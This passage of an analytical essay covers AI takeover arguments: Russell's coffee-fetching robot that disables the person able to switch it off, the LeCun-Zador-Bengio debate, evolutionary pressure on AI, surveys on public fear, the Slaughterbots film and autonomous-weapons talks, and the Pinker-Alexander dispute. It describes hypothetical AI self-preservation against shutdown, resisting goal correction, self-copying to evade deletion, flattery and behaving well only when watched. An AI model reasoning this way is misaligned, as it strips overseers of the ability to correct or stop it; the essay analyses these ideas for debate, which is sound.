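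Russell imagines a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. He models the problem as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model in which an agent chooses a series of actions to maximize its reward. A person might switch the robot off along the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Russell says the best plan always includes pressing the button, however small the chance of interference.

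Some invented numbers show why. The coffee is worth 1 point, and there is a 2% chance that the person switches the robot off before it delivers the coffee. If the robot leaves the person alone, its expected score is 0.98 points. If it presses the button first and loses no points by doing so, its expected score is 1 point. Pressing the button gives the higher expected score whenever the chance of interference is above zero, and the calculation doesn't involve anger, ambition or fear of death.

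But this reasoning holds only if pressing the button carries no risk. Suppose that attacking the person carries a 5% chance that other people will destroy the robot before it delivers the coffee. Pressing the button is then worth only 0.95 points, and the robot does better by leaving the person alone and risking being switched off. Zador made this objection in the debate, arguing that killing people would be risky for any robot that wasn't all-powerful. An all-powerful robot would have countless other options, such as putting a force field around its off switch.

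Russell correctly replied that he had only described the best plan for the problem as he had defined it. More importantly, he added that a robot nobody can ever switch off is also one of the outcomes researchers want to prevent. Zador's force field spares everyone's life but leaves people without control, so it is still a takeover, though a milder one.

LeCun gave five answers of his own:

- Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to protect itself.
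- Nobody would be stupid enough to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended goal without safeguards.
- Competent designers would include a way to add new terms to its goal if it behaved badly.
- Even a superintelligent machine would be physically vulnerable, much as a virus can kill a person far more intelligent than it is.
- A second machine, specialised in defeating the first, would always win if it had similar computing resources.

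The point about delivered coffee holds for small errands, but Olds's stock trader never finishes its task. Adding new terms to the goal is harder than it sounds because the machine, like Omohundro's chess robot, would have a reason to resist the change. Physical weakness is a limit, but less so for a program that can copy itself. A machine built to fight other machines might also have the wrong goals, as Bengio noted when he summarised the argument. LeCun answered that such machines would be more like police than soldiers, with authority only over other AIs.

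LeCun argued that nobody would be stupid enough to build an AI without safeguards, just as nobody would build a car without brakes. He also remarked that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell asked why it had stopped, if not because clicks were the wrong goal. Facebook's platform wasn't superintelligent, but it reached billions of people for hours every day, and clever engineers had still given it a bad objective. LeCun could fairly respond that they had also corrected it. He thought correction would be easier with machines than with people, since engineers can modify a machine's goals directly.

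By then hardly anyone was talking about instincts. Bengio concluded that everything depended on whether people could deal with misalignment, and suggested that LeCun and Zador might be content with a 99.9% chance of success while Russell was not. Zador agreed that nobody had solved the problem.

Russell's example therefore defeats the claim that a machine needs a drive to dominate before it has a reason to resist people. It is much weaker as a prediction, because he chose the goal and the button himself. A prediction about real systems would have to estimate how often the goals they end up with would make resistance worthwhile, given the risks and safeguards they face, and a single example can't provide that estimate. TurnTrout, in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, often agreed with Russell and Bengio but thought that "confusion hangs thick in the air", and warned that the exchange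 might disorient newcomers. One contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Fetch the Coffee* also pointed out that people worry about an agent that has no built-in routine for fetching coffee and must work out how to get it, rather than a simple machine on wheels with coffee on top.

### Could AI evolve after all?

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety disputes the claim that AI doesn't evolve. He argues that competition between companies and between armed forces is already a form of natural selection. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* explains that he expects this selection to make AI systems selfish and inclined to seek dominance, like other products of evolution. If he is right, LeCun and Zador's own account of where dominance comes from would be a reason to worry.

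Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) finds it surprising that the debate is so much more about instrumental convergence than about evolution. It gives alarming examples of what evolution can do: the pests and bacteria that best survive our attempts to kill them go on to reproduce, and after centuries of effort humans have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox.

But selection favours whatever gets copied, and at present people decide which AI systems to copy. When a company keeps the model its customers find most helpful, the process is more like dog breeding than the spread of resistant bacteria in a hospital. Breeding can still go wrong, for example if customers reward flattery or if a model behaves well only when someone is checking. The comparison with pests would be much closer if AI systems began copying themselves without permission, because the copies that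 avoided deletion would spread. Hendrycks's argument is therefore a reason to watch for self-copying in particular, but it doesn't show that commercial competition alone will produce a Skynet.

### Do the films shape what people believe?

People often blame the films for public fear of AI, but there is little evidence for this. djhdcj's *Skynet on the Brain*, for example, attributes much of the demand for regulation to an old fear of our own creations, which Cameron's films have made more vivid. Researchers who dislike press coverage often make a similar claim about news stories and their pictures, also with little evidence.

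One group of researchers called the belief that hostile coverage is to blame "Terminator Syndrome" and tested part of it. They used a Google program to rate the emotional tone of AI news from 1956 to 2018, and found no support for the idea that coverage was negative. This is a useful correction for scientists who assume the press is against them. But the program rated only words, so a cheerful article about a new chess computer would count as positive even if a picture of a metal skull appeared above it. An average can also hide a few frightening stories that readers remember best.

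Cave and colleagues surveyed 1,078 British adults through an online panel and weighted the answers to represent the population. They asked those who had heard of AI how they would describe it to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, 42% gave a plausible definition and 25% mentioned robots. Only 14 people mentioned any work of fiction, and two of them named *The Terminator*. Steven Spielberg's *AI: Artificial Intelligence* had six mentions, probably helped by its title.

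They then presented eight common ideas about AI, four hopeful and four fearful. These are the results for the one they called "Uprising", next to the fear that machines will replace people:

| | Uprising | Replacement of people |
|---|---|---|
| Had heard of it | 44% | 55% |
| Concerned | 45% | 51% |
| Excited | 7% | 8% |
| Thought it likely | 30% | 35% |
| Thought it unlikely | 16% | 12% |

The statement people saw was that AI "might enable computers to become more powerful than us". It mentions no robots or violence and is closer to the first premise of the takeover argument than to anything in the films, so the 30% figure doesn't show that 30% of the British public expects *Terminator*. Awareness of the idea was lower among people with less education and income, at 39% against 47%. Cave and colleagues found this surprising, since tabloids promote the idea heavily. They didn't ask which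 newspapers people read, so this is only weak evidence that the pictures have less effect than researchers suppose.

*Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) is the most detailed study of films. It began with focus groups of students and staff at the University of Texas at Austin, who watched clips from *Terminator 2* and discussed whether worry about its apocalypse was justified. Only one participant called such a scenario realistic, but then described a different one that was more or less the paperclip maximizer, in which a superintelligent AI that is stupid in one respect turns the world to ash while trying to "optimize some product".

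In the spring of 2020 the team surveyed 1,222 Americans, chosen to match the census on age, education and gender. When asked what images of AI came to mind, 527 chose killer robots and 647 chose helpful ones. 35% called the portrayal of AI in the *Terminator* films realistic, and 49% called it unrealistic. For *Black Mirror*, a television series about technology going wrong in everyday life, the figures were 57% and 29%. Of the fifteen films, series and games in the survey, the *Terminator* films had the highest share of people who thought their portrayal of AI was negative.

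Nader and colleagues also found that people who got their information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to believe that AI could take over the world. People who considered entertainment realistic were slightly more likely to believe this (108 of 455, or 24%) than those who considered it unrealistic (33 of 175, or 19%).

Nader and colleagues report a p-value of 0.005 for that gap, which would mean that chance alone would rarely produce one so large. But an ordinary chi-square test on the four counts they print gives about 0.19, which is weak evidence of any difference. Their test may have included people with no firm opinion about realism. Even a well-established link wouldn't show that films cause the belief, because someone who already expects a takeover will naturally find films about one more realistic.

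Another result fits badly with the idea that films frighten people. Among respondents who were optimistic or pessimistic about AI, 83% of those who found entertainment realistic were optimistic, compared with 64% of those who found it unrealistic. The question covered entertainment in general, so those who found it realistic may have been thinking of helpful robots. A question about *The Terminator* alone might have produced the opposite result.

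Both surveys are now mostly of historical interest. As NatCen (2025) notes in its work on British attitudes, people have been able to use AI directly since ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022. Before then, films were one of the few places where many of them had come across AI. Direct experience hasn't made them much happier about it. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, which compares American opinion in 2024 and 2025, finds no improvement in views of AI science even as more people used the technology. Respondents were most concerned that AI would have unintended consequences, which is a very broad worry but closer to misalignment than to a robot army.

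*The Rise of Artificial Intelligence Phobia!* (Samuel, Khanna and colleagues, 2025) used language-processing software to analyse nearly 70,000 headlines about AI and found wording likely to cause fear. This is less cheerful than the older study of tone, but the two findings are compatible, because coverage can be positive on average and still include many alarming headlines. Coverage may also have changed since 2018. Counting frightening words doesn't show whether they frightened readers, and neither study measured the effect of a picture. To measure that, researchers would have to show the same article to different people with and without a Terminator at the top. The closest study so far is a survey experiment on killer-robot films, which concerned opinions about autonomous weapons.

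Such an experiment would also need to test whether the pictures make people worry less. *Centering Public Perceptions on Translating AI Into Clinical Practice* describes a series of discussions with British patients and members of the public. One participant recalled first coming across AI in Arnold Schwarzenegger's films, which to them represented "a fantasy world". The paper counts this among the misconceptions from popular culture that can cause fear or confusion, but someone who thinks of AI as fantasy might also take its dangers less seriously.

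## Slaughterbots and autonomous weapons

In 2017, Stuart Russell helped to make a film about machines that kill people but have no goals of their own. He was campaigning for a treaty against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack. In an interview for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (Crowder, 2017), he described meeting a very senior US Defense Department official who had consulted his experts and assured Russell that there was no risk of autonomous weapons taking over the world like Skynet. Russell was worried about something else, and decided that a film would make it clearer than another talk.

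### The film

In *Slaughterbots* (2017), a film of just under eight minutes, the head of a fictional arms company presents on stage a drone that fits in his hand. It recognises faces, dodges attempts to stop it, and attacks a mannequin. Swarms of these drones then kill members of the US Congress and university students in several countries, and nobody knows who sent them. At the end, Russell says that people can still prevent this future and asks viewers to join the campaign against such weapons.

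Russell had written a one-page outline, but little of it survived. The production company came up with the sales pitch. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risks from advanced technology, paid for the film. The drones are entirely computer-generated. Russell (2022) recalls that many of his colleagues in AI thought the company in the film and its presentation were real.

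The film premiered in Geneva in November 2017, at a meeting of the countries that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The Russian ambassador angrily asked Russell why they were discussing science fiction, saying such weapons couldn't exist for another 25 or 30 years. Online, the film had over 2 million views within about a month. The institute released a sequel in 2021, *Slaughterbots – if human: kill()*, which shows more fictional attacks on civilians and again calls for a ban on weapons that target people.

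Nothing in the film requires superintelligence. Russell compares an autonomous weapon to a chess program, which chooses its own moves once someone presses "start". The program isn't conscious and doesn't hate its opponent. In 2015 he told diplomats that all the component technologies already existed. He also said that a weapon is in one respect easier to build than a self-driving car, because a car must not make mistakes, while an army would be satisfied with a weapon that works 80% of the time.

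Autonomy makes much larger attacks possible. Russell told Crowder that somebody with a few dozen drones may as well use human pilots, who were still better at the job, but somebody with tens of thousands can't find that many pilots. Once software makes the decision to kill, a handful of people can launch as many weapons as they can buy, which is why Russell calls autonomous weapons potential weapons of mass destruction.

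The drones obey the people who launched them, so they are not misaligned, and making them more obedient would make them more dangerous. The film supports only part of the takeover argument's last premise. It suggests that small machines could kill a great many people without exotic technology, but it gives no reason to expect that an AI would try to.

### Three different dangers

A picture of a drone swarm can't show who launched it or why. It can illustrate people using autonomous weapons deliberately, a military losing control of its own weapons, or a misaligned AI seizing them. These dangers call for different evidence and different policies:

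| Danger | Evidence that bears on it | Policies that would help |
|---|---|---|
| People use the weapons for mass killing | Prices, production, defences, and who has the weapons | A ban or limits on production, checks on buyers, better defences |
| A military loses control of its weapons | Error rates in tests and in war, records of near misses | Human approval of attacks, testing, ways to call an attack off, hotlines between rivals |
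| A misaligned AI seizes the weapons | Whether capable AI systems seek power, and whether they could break into military networks | Alignment research, secure networks, limits on building such AI |

People can lose control of an autonomous weapon without it rebelling. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the operator of such a weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where. Russell mentions that a false alarm could lead to real, automated retaliation. In Undark's *The Technology for Autonomous Weapons Exists. What Now?* (2024), the philosopher Erich Riesen says that these weapons operate by rules they cannot disobey. This offers some reassurance to people who fear a rebellion like Skynet's, but a weapon that follows its rules can still start a war in a situation its designers didn't foresee.

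A policy that works against one danger can do little about the others. In late 2019 a small group of supporters and opponents of a ban met at the Boston home of the physicist Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, and considered a compromise that would ban only autonomous weapons below a certain size, as the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 had banned small exploding projectiles. This would rule out the swarms in the film but leave the major powers free to build autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft. Those weapons are the most likely to turn a false alarm into a war between major powers, and probably the most useful to a misaligned AI.

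Requiring a person to approve each attack would help more broadly. Mass attacks would need more people, someone would have a chance to notice errors, and a hostile AI would have to deceive or persuade people before it could fire a weapon. But this requirement would not stop AIs that relied on money and human allies instead, like those Karnofsky describes.

### How the dangers get blended

The press often illustrated AI stories with Terminators, including stories about autonomous weapons. Russell complains that this made people think the weapons were science fiction. He was pleased when stills from *Slaughterbots* gradually began to replace the Terminators.

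Defence officials have used the same films to make different points. Reynolds (2023) describes how General Paul Selva, then the second most senior officer in the US military, spoke in 2016 of a "Terminator conundrum" and wondered how anyone would know what was in an armed machine's mind. Selva was worried about control, while Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, was worried about losing an arms race. Work asked what the United States would do if its rivals "go to Terminators" that make faster decisions, even bad ones, and his question could easily be taken as a reason to build the machines.

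Naked Capitalism's *Coffee Break* (2025) discusses drone warfare under the heading "Drones Alone (aka Skynet)". Before that, it argues that an army acts faster without a human decision to fire, so competition will push armies to let drones decide. This is plausible, but it describes people choosing to hand over control because they want to win, whereas Skynet's operators in the film want to take control back and can't.

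Some of the blending of autonomous weapons with existential risk comes from the campaigners. Slashdot's *Musk-Backed 'Slaughterbots' Video Will Warn the UN About Killer Microdrones* quotes a news report that introduced the Future of Life Institute as a group dedicated to reducing existential risks from advanced AI, so a reader could easily suppose that the drones were the existential risk. In March 2020 the institute interviewed the weapons expert Paul Scharre on its AI Alignment Podcast and asked him about both accidental escalation and whether AI threatens humanity's existence. Its 2021 episode *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* included the idea that governing autonomous weapons would set norms for other global AI issues.

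Countries that learned to agree on weapons might find it easier to agree on more general AI, which is a reasonable argument for working on both subjects. *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, makes the connection in its title. But the link is between institutions rather than dangers, and a photograph can't show it.

Campaigners have also tried to separate the issue of autonomous weapons from that of AI takeover. In 2015 a supporter of a ban on such weapons argued in The Conversation that the case for it did not depend on robots becoming sentient, and that "stupid AI" in armed drones would be bad enough.

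### Scharre against Russell

Scharre had helped to write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. A month after the premiere he attacked the film in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. In the opening, which his think tank reprinted as CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), he says the film "works great" as propaganda and fails miserably as an argument. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018), an opinion piece hostile to the film, quotes the four assumptions that Scharre found in it:

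1. Governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction.
2. No effective defences against them exist.
3. Governments can't keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
4. Terrorists can launch large, coordinated attacks.

Scharre rated these from questionable to "completely fanciful". Russell replied in the same magazine with Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre and Ariel Conn, all from the institute. The blog post *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) reproduces much of their reply.

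On mass production, they answered that the Switchblade, a small American drone designed to kill people, was already mass-produced and that armies could easily turn it on civilians. They added that 103 tiny drones, released by the US Air Force from three fighter aircraft, had flown as a swarm in 2016. Neither example fully supported their point, because the Switchblade depended on a radio link and the swarm was unarmed. But they correctly predicted that an arms race would make such weapons cheaper and far more numerous. *Autonomous Systems Wage War*, a newsletter article on the drone war of 2025, cites Vladimir Putin's statement that Russia had produced 1.5 million drones in a year. It also describes small swarms in Ukraine, for which people decide on the use of force in advance.

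Scharre's narrower doubt has held up. Armies are buying enormous numbers of drones to fight other armies, but there is no clear sign that any government is stockpiling the film's face-recognising killer drones to use against a population.

Scharre thought the idea that nobody could defend themselves was a "farce". The American government was working on ways to shoot down, jam or catch small drones, and he thought something as simple as chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. Russell and colleagues replied by citing the Blitz, the German bombing of Britain in 1940 and 1941. The British had as strong a motive as anyone to find countermeasures, but after 40,000 bomber sorties theirs were at most 1.5% effective. The comparison shows that motivation isn't enough in the short term, but it is weak evidence about the longer term, and British air defences improved later in the war.

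Both sides were partly right about defences. According to *Autonomous Systems Wage War*, Russia's strategy is to overwhelm Ukraine's defences by filling the sky with cheap drones every night. This suggests that the defences work to some extent, but that large numbers of drones can help overcome them. Wire can protect a doorway or a vehicle, but not everybody in a city. Russell had made a similar point to Crowder when asked whether friendly swarms could fight hostile ones. He said they could, but they would have to be in place nearly everywhere that someone might attack.

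Scharre accepted that nobody could prevent people from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons, but he denied that terrorists would get large numbers of military ones and manage to use them together. Russell and colleagues answered that autonomy solves the coordination problem, because the weapons don't need trained people to operate them. They estimated that the Islamic State group's 2015 budget of about $2 billion was probably enough to buy millions of such weapons "if they were available on the black market", though that availability was most of what Scharre disputed.

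So far the evidence favours him. Nine years after the film, before the Geneva conference of November 2026, the UN human rights office was still warning that autonomous weapons could become increasingly accessible to armed groups and criminals in the future unless countries banned them, according to Anews. Three years after the film, a sceptical commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post remarked that nobody seemed to be publicly developing drones like the film's, which suggested that they were not so easy or useful. The absence of an attack is only moderate evidence, though, because the weapons that would make one possible are still getting cheaper.

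They also disagreed about treaties. Scharre argued that the technology was already too common to control, and the reply describes him as claiming that a ban would be ineffective or even counterproductive. Russell and colleagues said that history contradicted him. Russell's best example, which he gave to Crowder, was chemical weapons. Recipes are easy to find, but the treaty stops countries from mass-producing the weapons, and chemical companies must check who places large orders. A treaty doesn't need to stop every small workshop if the danger comes from large quantities.

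This is a good answer to the claim that a ban is useless if some people violate it. But drones are harder to ban than chemical weapons, because armies now depend on them and because a piloted drone can look exactly like an autonomous one. Inspectors would need to know what the software does. Mass production of piloted drones has therefore made the danger in the film more credible and a ban more difficult.

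The ambassador's prediction of 25 or 30 years has held up worse than anything Scharre or Russell wrote, and hardly anybody now describes the technology as decades away. Russell cites a 2021 UN report on Libya, which said that Turkish-made Kargu drones had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating fighters the year before. The quoted words don't establish that the drones chose their own targets, and Anews cautions that public information often leaves the human role in an attack unclear.

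The film also leaves out AI systems that help to choose targets for ordinary weapons. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian article relaying a Guardian report of November 2026, says that Israel and the United States had used such systems for tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran, with a huge number of casualties. Reynolds had warned that talk of Terminators could distract people from this sort of AI, which analyses data and supports decisions, and a film about tiny drones can do the same.

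### The talks in Geneva

When the film premiered, the members of the CCW agreed to keep talking. Russell told Crowder that the odds of a ban within ten years were less than even. By 2022 he counted 30 countries in favour of a treaty, but the United States and Russia were preventing any discussion of a binding one.

Support has grown a lot since then. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate from a draft that a group of government experts had been preparing. The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. In October, 163 states supported a call in a General Assembly committee to negotiate an instrument, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

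At the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, members gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and left open whether it would be legally binding. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. All 128 members must agree, so a small minority can block a treaty. The UN's disarmament chief called the result a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

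Russell's forecast therefore looks sound. The new mandate runs past the end of his ten years, so a ban before then would have to come from outside the CCW. He expected the campaign to move to the General Assembly, which doesn't need unanimity, and countries have bypassed the CCW before, when they banned cluster munitions in 2008. A treaty without the main military powers would stigmatize the weapons but wouldn't directly stop those powers from producing them.

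### Does "killer robots" frighten people?

Opponents of a ban often accuse campaigners of using science fiction to scare the public. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this in an experiment published in 2018 in International Studies Quarterly, and summarised it for Good Authority. They surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and varied two things:

- The wording. Some people answered questions about "killer robots", others about autonomous weapons.
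- The order. Half the sample said which of a list of popular films and series they had seen, several of them featuring killer robots, before giving their views on the weapons. The other half gave their views first.

Neither change had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons, and among the keenest fans this link was stronger if they had answered the questions about films first. When people explained their opposition in their own words, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or practical reasons.

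Young and Carpenter conclude that fear of the weapons themselves explains most of the opposition. The experiment supports this fairly well for the label but is less informative about films, because Young and Carpenter couldn't assign people a lifetime of watching science fiction, and fans may differ from others in many ways. The stronger reaction among primed fans is better evidence of an effect because the order of the questions was random, but a result that appears only in one small group is more likely to be a fluke. With about 500 people in each half, the survey could easily have missed a real difference of four or five percentage points. Asking whether someone has seen *The Terminator* is also a much weaker stimulus than showing them *Slaughterbots*.

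Other studies also suggest that people's beliefs about the weapons matter more than what the weapons are called. Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, reported in Duck of Minerva (2016) that support rises when a survey presents the weapons as more necessary. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, a later experiment with a large American sample, found that attitudes depend significantly on whether people think the weapons make more errors than human-operated ones. A campaign would probably change more minds by arguing about error rates than about robots, whatever pictures it used.

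### Who gained from the blending

The blending seems to have made the campaign against autonomous weapons somewhat less credible to officials. The Pentagon official reassured Russell about the wrong danger, and the Russian ambassador had an excuse not to discuss the weapons themselves. But it is hard to believe either government would otherwise have signed a treaty. Russell attributes American and British resistance to the wish to stay militarily superior. Public opposition was high with or without the phrase "killer robots", though Carpenter thinks the phrase did affect media coverage. The campaign probably gained attention and lost only a little credibility, and the film helped by giving editors a more accurate picture to print.

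The gains are more doubtful for people worried about AI takeover. *Slaughterbots* makes it easier to imagine how software could kill on a large scale, without the hatred that people read into Skynet. But viewers learn from it to fear the person who launches the drones. Someone who took it as an illustration of misalignment might conclude that a weapons treaty would solve the problem, or that an AI without weapons was harmless. More than a decade of talks on autonomous weapons has also failed to produce a binding rule, so they have not yet been the successful trial run for governing AI that some people hoped for. This is discouraging but not conclusive, because countries might be more willing to restrict a system that threatened its own makers than a weapon that threatens their enemies.

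These judgements rest mostly on anecdotes. Researchers could show *Slaughterbots* to a random half of a sample, then ask everyone separately about terrorists with drones, military accidents and AI takeover. This would show whether the film changes opinions about the danger it depicts and whether it also changes opinions about the other two. Nobody seems to have done this. It would be harder to learn whether the film influenced the diplomats in Geneva, whose governments had largely decided their positions before the screening.

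## Ridicule as an argument against AI risk

The Russian ambassador who dismissed *Slaughterbots* as science fiction at least gave a reason that people could check. Much of the mockery of AI takeover comes without one. A critic mentions paperclips, calls them ridiculous and moves on, leaving readers to fill in something like this:

1. The scenario is absurd.
2. The case for AI risk rests on the scenario.
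3. So the case for AI risk fails.

Calling a scenario absurd is a good argument against AI risk only if "absurd" implies that the scenario is false, or at least very unlikely, and if the case for AI risk depends on that scenario.

### What "absurd" can mean

People call a scenario absurd because it is unfamiliar, because it is physically impossible, or because it is very unlikely.

The unfamiliarity of an AI takeover scenario isn't evidence against it. In 1800 almost anyone would have laughed at the idea of transplanting a dead man's heart into a living woman. A sense of strangeness is a good guide to things we have plenty of experience with, such as scam emails, but nobody has any experience of a machine that far exceeds the best humans at nearly everything.

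A better argument than ridicule is that most strange predictions about technology have been wrong, so a new one should start with a low probability. Freitas-Groff (2018), in *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?*, accepted that people have made many mistaken predictions but denied that this lets us dismiss all such worries. That seems right, because evidence can then raise or lower the initial probability.

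A scenario can be ruled out if it is physically impossible. As far as physicists know, no AI can send a cyborg back to 1984, as happens in *The Terminator*. "Diamondoid bacteria" may be impossible too, though titotal was willing to grant them a chance of up to 10%. Turning the Earth into paperclips breaks no known law of physics, although most of the planet is not made of suitable material.

Critics are right that a literal paperclip maximizer is very unlikely, and people who worry about AI risk mostly agree. But that doesn't mean we can ignore the risk. Homeowners insure against fires they don't expect. Freitas-Groff thought that even a small probability of disaster from AI would justify spending at least modest resources on it.

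### Whether the case needs the scenario

The takeover argument rests on four premises and doesn't depend on the paperclip scenario, unlike a forecast that AI will kill everyone with biological weapons in 2030, which is credible only if that particular scenario is plausible.

The paperclip maximizer can count against the general argument only as a *reductio ad absurdum*, which refutes a claim by showing that it implies something impossible. The orthogonality thesis implies that a highly intelligent machine could have making paperclips as its only goal, so if such a machine is impossible, the thesis is false. But the critic has to explain why it is impossible, and ridicule doesn't do that. Pinker did offer an explanation, arguing that a machine that intelligent would understand what its makers meant, but an AI could understand them and still have a different goal.

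Pinker has also attacked the reasoning directly. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes his complaint that discussions of the threat ignore evolutionary biology, psychology, the history of technology and everything else outside "the theater of the imagination". He said people start with a couple of assumptions and add "one dubious assumption after another". The blogger who posted the remarks called them harsh but close to his own view.

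This is a better objection than mockery, because we can put numbers on it. Suppose a critic gives each of the four premises a 50% chance of being true if the earlier ones are. The chance of takeover by this route is about 6%. At 70% for each premise it is 24%, and at 20% it is about 1 in 600. So a long chain of doubtful assumptions doesn't by itself make the conclusion preposterous. To call it preposterous, the critic has to be fairly sure that several premises are false or almost certain that one is, and should say which.

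### Pinker and Alexander

On 20 September 2026, Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, posted on X that Pinker had done enough "calling us paranoid and preposterous" and offered to debate him anywhere. Pinker refused in his open letter of 26 September, writing that formal debates reduce a complex issue to a dichotomy and "select for zingers and gotchas". He stood by his view that most of the scenarios are preposterous, but also offered four arguments about AI in general.

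Pinker's first objection, as Alexander quotes it in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, was that believers treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through dull and clever people to an AI with "perfect omniscience". He argued that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can't know more about the world than observation and experiment allow. This is an argument against the premise that AI could become far more capable than humans, and it doesn't depend on the paperclip example.

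Alexander replied that his case needed nothing philosophically dubious, only the common-sense observation that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. He expects later models to be more intelligent again, until at some point they pass humans. He then gave evidence that abilities tend to go together:

- Psychologists who test rats, primates and birds find that animals good at one mental task tend to be good at others.
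- Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI systems' scores on tests from grammar to software engineering.

Alexander also brought up Pinker's record of predictions about AI. In 2022 Alexander had expected larger models to stop failing at questions such as how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and then one more, and Pinker had disagreed. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that AIs still couldn't work out that a person who was alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that they would improve exponentially. Models soon solved problems like these.

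On this point the two men do answer each other, and Alexander makes the stronger argument. If one system is better than another at almost everything, it is reasonable to call it more intelligent, even if the word is vague in closer cases. Alexander concedes that present AI is "spiky", meaning better than people at some things and worse at others, but he expects that as it continues to improve, even its weak areas will eventually surpass human level.

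His evidence is much less helpful on the other half of Pinker's argument, because correlated test scores can't show how quickly an AI could learn things that nobody has yet measured. If experiments are slow, as titotal argued about nanotechnology, an AI could excel at every test and still have to wait for laboratory results. But Pinker overstates how much knowledge his opponents' argument requires, since humans dominate every other large animal without being omniscient.

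Alexander also says that we have "no compelling argument for placing the asymptote at any particular point", where the asymptote is the level at which progress flattens out. That is a good reply to anyone who is sure that AI will stop just short of human ability, but it applies equally to anyone who is sure that AI will go far beyond it. Progress might flatten out slightly above the best humans, and an AI at that level may not be able to defeat all of them together.

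Alexander also used ridicule, and his example shows how it can work as an argument. He described a 2017 joke paper by Garfinkel and colleagues. *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines* sets out to prove that no machine could ever be larger than a human. It argues that every object is big in some ways and small in others, so it is unsophisticated to ask whether a machine could be "bigger" than a person. A snake is long but only a few inches tall, and a bubble has a large surface but almost nothing inside. A cruise ship is obviously bigger than a person, so the reasoning must be flawed, and Alexander thinks Pinker's reasoning about intelligence has the same flaw.

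The joke works because its silly conclusion follows from the same kind of reasoning that Pinker used. Mockery of the paperclip maximizer usually lacks this connection to the reasoning it targets, since the takeover argument doesn't include a prediction that anybody will build one. The parody is still limited, because we can see that a cruise ship is bigger than a person, but nobody has yet seen a machine that surpasses humans as clearly in every field, and whether there will be one is the point in dispute.

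Pinker admitted in his September letter that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and had not expected AI companies to release products so recklessly, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report on the letter. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without proper restraints seriously, and wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight, accountability and human control.

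That last risk is close to what Alexander worries about. An agent that acts without proper restraints and does things nobody intended is a misaligned AI on a small scale. The two disagree about whether the problem could grow until nobody could correct it.

According to the same report, Pinker also argued that scenarios like the paperclip maximizer confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate. This argument doesn't address instrumental convergence, which gives a machine a reason to seek control even without such a wish. The objection is old. In 2022, after an exchange between Pinker and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, a commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* was saddened that Pinker, whom they admired, had spent years on the subject without showing familiarity with instrumental convergence. Another commenter objected to Pinker's phrase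 about an "alpha-male lust for domination".

Pinker returned to the subject at much greater length on 23 November. He opened with the ending of *AI 2027* rather than with paperclips, which was fairer because *AI 2027* was presented at least partly as a forecast. He compared the ending to Tom Lehrer's comic song of 1959 about everyone dying together in a nuclear war, though nuclear war was a real danger.

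He also remarked that, by Alexander's estimate, extinction was more likely than Marco Rubio winning the Republican nomination in 2028. The comparison makes the estimate sound silly, but its serious point is that the odds on Rubio come from a betting market, where people lose money if they are wrong. Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out. But that is a reason to distrust low estimates as much as high ones.

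### Are the numbers made up?

"P(doom)" is the usual shorthand for the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical letter to both men, quotes Pinker's description of estimates of this probability as "moods with decimal points". In *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), the economist Tim Harford similarly jokes that people who find it tiring to keep track of every consideration can just make up a number.

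The joke has some truth in it. Alexander put the figure at 20% in June, Robbins gives it as 25 to 30%, and Pinker cites a post in which it was one in three. Such a spread is what we would expect from rough judgement. Nobody has a formula for it. (In fairness, none of these figures has a decimal point.)

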